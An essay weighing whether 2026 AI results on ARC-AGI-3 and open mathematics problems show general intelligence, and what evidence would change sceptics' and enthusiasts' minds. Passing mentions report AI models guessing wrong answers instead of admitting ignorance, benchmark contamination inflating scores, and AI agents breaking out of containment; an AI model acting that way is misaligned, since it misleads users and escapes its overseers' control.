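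The ARC-AGI-2 scores probably overstate the models' ability to handle new problems. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although nobody had mentioned either the code or the benchmark to it. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on many similar puzzles, deliberately or not. It therefore made the secret games of ARC-AGI-3 quite different from the public ones.

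Between turns, the model in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers setups built for the benchmark unfair but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

There is good evidence for his distinction. Researchers built special software around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. With it, the model's score on one other game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another stayed at 0%. The adapted setup contains no such knowledge of the games, so the 100% is a legitimate result. However, it depends on a change in the rules that favours AI, since the foundation had planned to publish official scores only for models without additional software.

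At launch, the foundation wrote that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching people's efficiency in games it had never seen. In September, GPT-6 Astra did so in the adapted setup. It needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation had expected such efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. That expectation was wrong, and so was the broader claim that language models can't quickly adapt to anything unfamiliar.

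The model used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, whereas the foundation paid people about $18 for each game they attempted and solved. Costs fall quickly, so this price gap matters more to employers today than to a forecast for 2035.

The foundation calls the result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It had said beforehand that full marks would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Its next tests may cover open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

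Chollet wrote in 2019 that a program at human level on ARC would let people show a machine a few examples and have it perform a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like reasoning. Today's models do this for many tasks on a computer, but not all.

The foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target, and replaces each test once AI has solved it. Failing one of these tests can show that AGI hasn't arrived, since a general system should pass every test that ordinary people pass. But passing shows only that one test no longer reveals the gap. For a forecaster, how long each test lasted may be more useful. The first lasted about five years, leading models passed ARC-AGI-2's prize threshold of 85% within about 15 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. Three tests with different designs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect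 the next one to last a decade.

### The mathematics of 2026

The other major test of the inference is mathematics, where many people thought that success required real insight. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026), a mathematician at the University of Toronto, writes that three years earlier AI systems couldn't reliably add two numbers, and that by September they were resolving major open questions on their own. Litt had earlier been more cautious, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*.

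A count of solved problems can mislead if the problems are obscure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that people had solved some of these years earlier. As late as August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded only that mathematical discovery had probably sped up and that the value of AI's contributions was hard to measure.

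*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, to account for importance. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. They resolved 95 of the top 300 in 2026. According to the breakdown quoted in *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026), people working without AI resolved seven of these, and AI resolved the other 88 by itself or with people.

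Only a minority of these results are counterexamples, which are easier to discount because a machine may find them by searching through a great many candidates. Refuting a claim about all whole numbers takes only one number that breaks it, whereas a proof has to cover infinitely many cases. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found the same share, 78 of 372, among the problems on which OpenAI released results in October.

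These results refute the belief that AI would contribute mainly counterexamples, and they add to the evidence against the predictions by Bouchard and by Dean and Naibo about what AI could discover. They don't refute the claim that AI's success depends on something specific to mathematics.

The best-known defender of that claim is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. His test case is the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the help of Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived, comparing it to Deep Blue's victory. He gives two main reasons.

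The first is that Alpöge guided the work for months, which AGI would have made unnecessary. This is a fair argument against the claim that AGI exists, but it is weaker evidence about how near AGI is. It also applies less well to OpenAI's October results, which took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, according to Leech and colleagues.

Marcus's second reason is stronger. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and on more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into it. Medicine and business have no comparable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help mathematics more than other fields, so he didn't invent this explanation after the fact.

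Marcus had been less decided in October, when he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI's system could be a real step towards AGI or could have no generality at all. He said nobody could tell because OpenAI hadn't disclosed its architecture, procedure or failure rate. Leech and colleagues supplied the failure rate three days later. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. Most of Marcus's complaint still stands, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs.

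Whether the proofs show creativity is harder to settle. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that OpenAI's model used one of Sauer's favourite tricks in "deeply creative" solutions to two completely unrelated problems. A sceptic could say the model was recombining its training data. But Sauer says that mathematicians, too, have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. A definition of creativity that excludes recombination would therefore exclude much human mathematics as well.

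### Uneven ability

If general intelligence had produced these results, one would expect the same models to do well at easier things. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer).

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that got full marks on ARC-AGI-3, gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance on 59% of the questions it didn't get right. If it answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and admit ignorance on 16.

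The firm's autumn figures for other models were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Such large differences between systems of the same general kind suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model and isn't a fixed limit of the technology, so it is weak evidence for a long timeline. Guessing does help to explain why ability is so uneven in practice, because Lean catches a bad guess in mathematics at once, while one made in a law office may go into a letter to a client.

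This fits both the poor results on realistic work that METR and Epoch AI reported in November and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that intelligence isn't a single scale. A forecaster can't measure the distance to AGI by averaging the strong and weak results, because an employer who needs both abilities has to wait for the one that develops more slowly.

Economic figures seem to support the same conclusion. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Sceptics ask why so few companies are earning more from AI if it is close to general intelligence.

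Several things other than weak AI could explain the flat 37%. McKinsey published the survey in August, before the strongest current models came out. The figure is a share of companies, not an amount of money, so it would stay the same if the effect doubled at every company that already had one. Companies also take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption is much slower than invention. On their view, we should expect a flat figure even when AI improves fast, so the figure can't show that AI isn't improving.

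Marcus makes a similar point about the Riemann proof, quoting a remark that it won't help anyone negotiate a contract. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but argues that people who dwell on this misunderstand how progress in mathematics eventually advances science and technology. Both can be right, since Marcus is talking about next year's profits. Neither point is about whether the system that found the proofs is general.

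### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

Aaronson also makes the common complaint that sceptics keep changing what would impress them. In Aaronson (2026), *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named certain events as the time to panic, among them AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics. Such things have now happened, and he calls the response a "neverending shell game", in which people say that nobody ever denied AI could do this, then name something else that would really impress them.

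*On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) gives a recent example. Less than a week after news of the Riemann proof, another researcher told Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, that AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Hardly any human has done so either, so by this standard almost no one is creative.

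Sceptics answer that the earlier tests were poor stand-ins for what they meant. Sometimes this is plainly right. Hofstadter was wrong to think that top-level chess required general intelligence, so Deep Blue's win in 1997 did not show that it was generally intelligent. Some sceptics also took their position before the results were known. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) argued in April, months before OpenAI's release, that mathematics exists to produce understanding and that theorems are only a by-product. By that standard the Riemann proof has achieved little so far, since it runs to 250,000 pages and, according to Marcus, nobody has yet drawn a general lesson from it.

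Bayes' rule shows what separates a reasonable revision from an evasion. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that a system is close to general intelligence. If it is, the sceptic thinks it has a 90% chance of passing some test, and if it isn't, a 5% chance. When the system passes, the probability that it is close to general intelligence should rise to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

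If the sceptic decides afterwards that a narrow system would have had a 60% chance of passing, the result is only 14%. The whole dispute is about whether 5% or 60% was the right figure, and people are bad at judging this once they know the outcome. A sceptic who gives the 60% beforehand, with a reason, isn't changing the estimate to fit the outcome.

Changing the figure afterwards can still be right, but the person who changes it should then trust their judgement less. Someone who has said five times that only a general intelligence could do something, and has withdrawn the claim each time, has learned that they can't tell which tasks need general intelligence. They should be less confident about the sixth task, and also about when AGI will arrive, because their belief that it is far away probably rested on the same sense of what is hard.

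Enthusiasts can make the same mistake when a system fails. If they would have treated a pass as strong evidence for AGI, they can't dismiss a failure by blaming the test's format, unless they can show that a better format fixes it. OpenAI showed this for ARC-AGI-3, but nobody has shown it for the models' disappointing results on realistic office work.

### What would change each side's mind

Some sceptics have named results that would count against them. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five tasks that he thought AI wouldn't manage by 2029:

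- explain what is going on in a film;
- answer questions about a novel;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description;
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus would lose the bet if AI could do at least three of these tasks. The many Lean proofs produced this autumn suggest that AI is close to managing the last one, if it can't already. Working as a cook is much harder, but Marcus could lose even if AI can't do it.

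Chollet gave a more open-ended criterion in December 2024. He wrote that people will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Nobody can prove that creating such a task is impossible, but the foundation could make the criterion practical by giving designers a year and a fixed budget to create one, and announcing in advance what it would conclude if they failed.

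In talks over several years, LeCun has pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without any training. A robot that learned new household jobs as quickly would answer his main objection, but another theorem wouldn't. For Mitchell, the study with Beger suggests that the relevant evidence would be models that get puzzles right for the intended reasons, and still do so when researchers vary the format.

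No single demonstration could satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) they deny that there is any threshold of ability at which AI's effects suddenly change. Evidence about use could still refute their view. If McKinsey's 37% jumped to 80% within a year and employers began to replace whole departments, it would no longer be credible to call adoption slow.

People who expect AGI soon have named fewer results that would count against their view. Greenblatt had to write the conditions under which Anthropic's forecast would fail, because the company hadn't. Chen and colleagues hold that general intelligence has already arrived and that gaps don't count against it, which leaves little that a future model could do to prove them wrong. Aaronson lists the events that persuaded him but none that would make him doubt.

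A useful test would be one on which the two sides expect different results. Both now expect AI to prove more theorems, so another proof would hardly change either side's view. They disagree about work that no computer can mark, such as running a clinical trial or advising a company over several months. If AI's results on such work improved as fast as its mathematics did in 2026, Marcus's explanation would fail. If they hardly improved by the end of 2028 while AI kept producing many proofs, those who see the proofs as a sign of general intelligence would have to explain why that intelligence didn't help with this other work.
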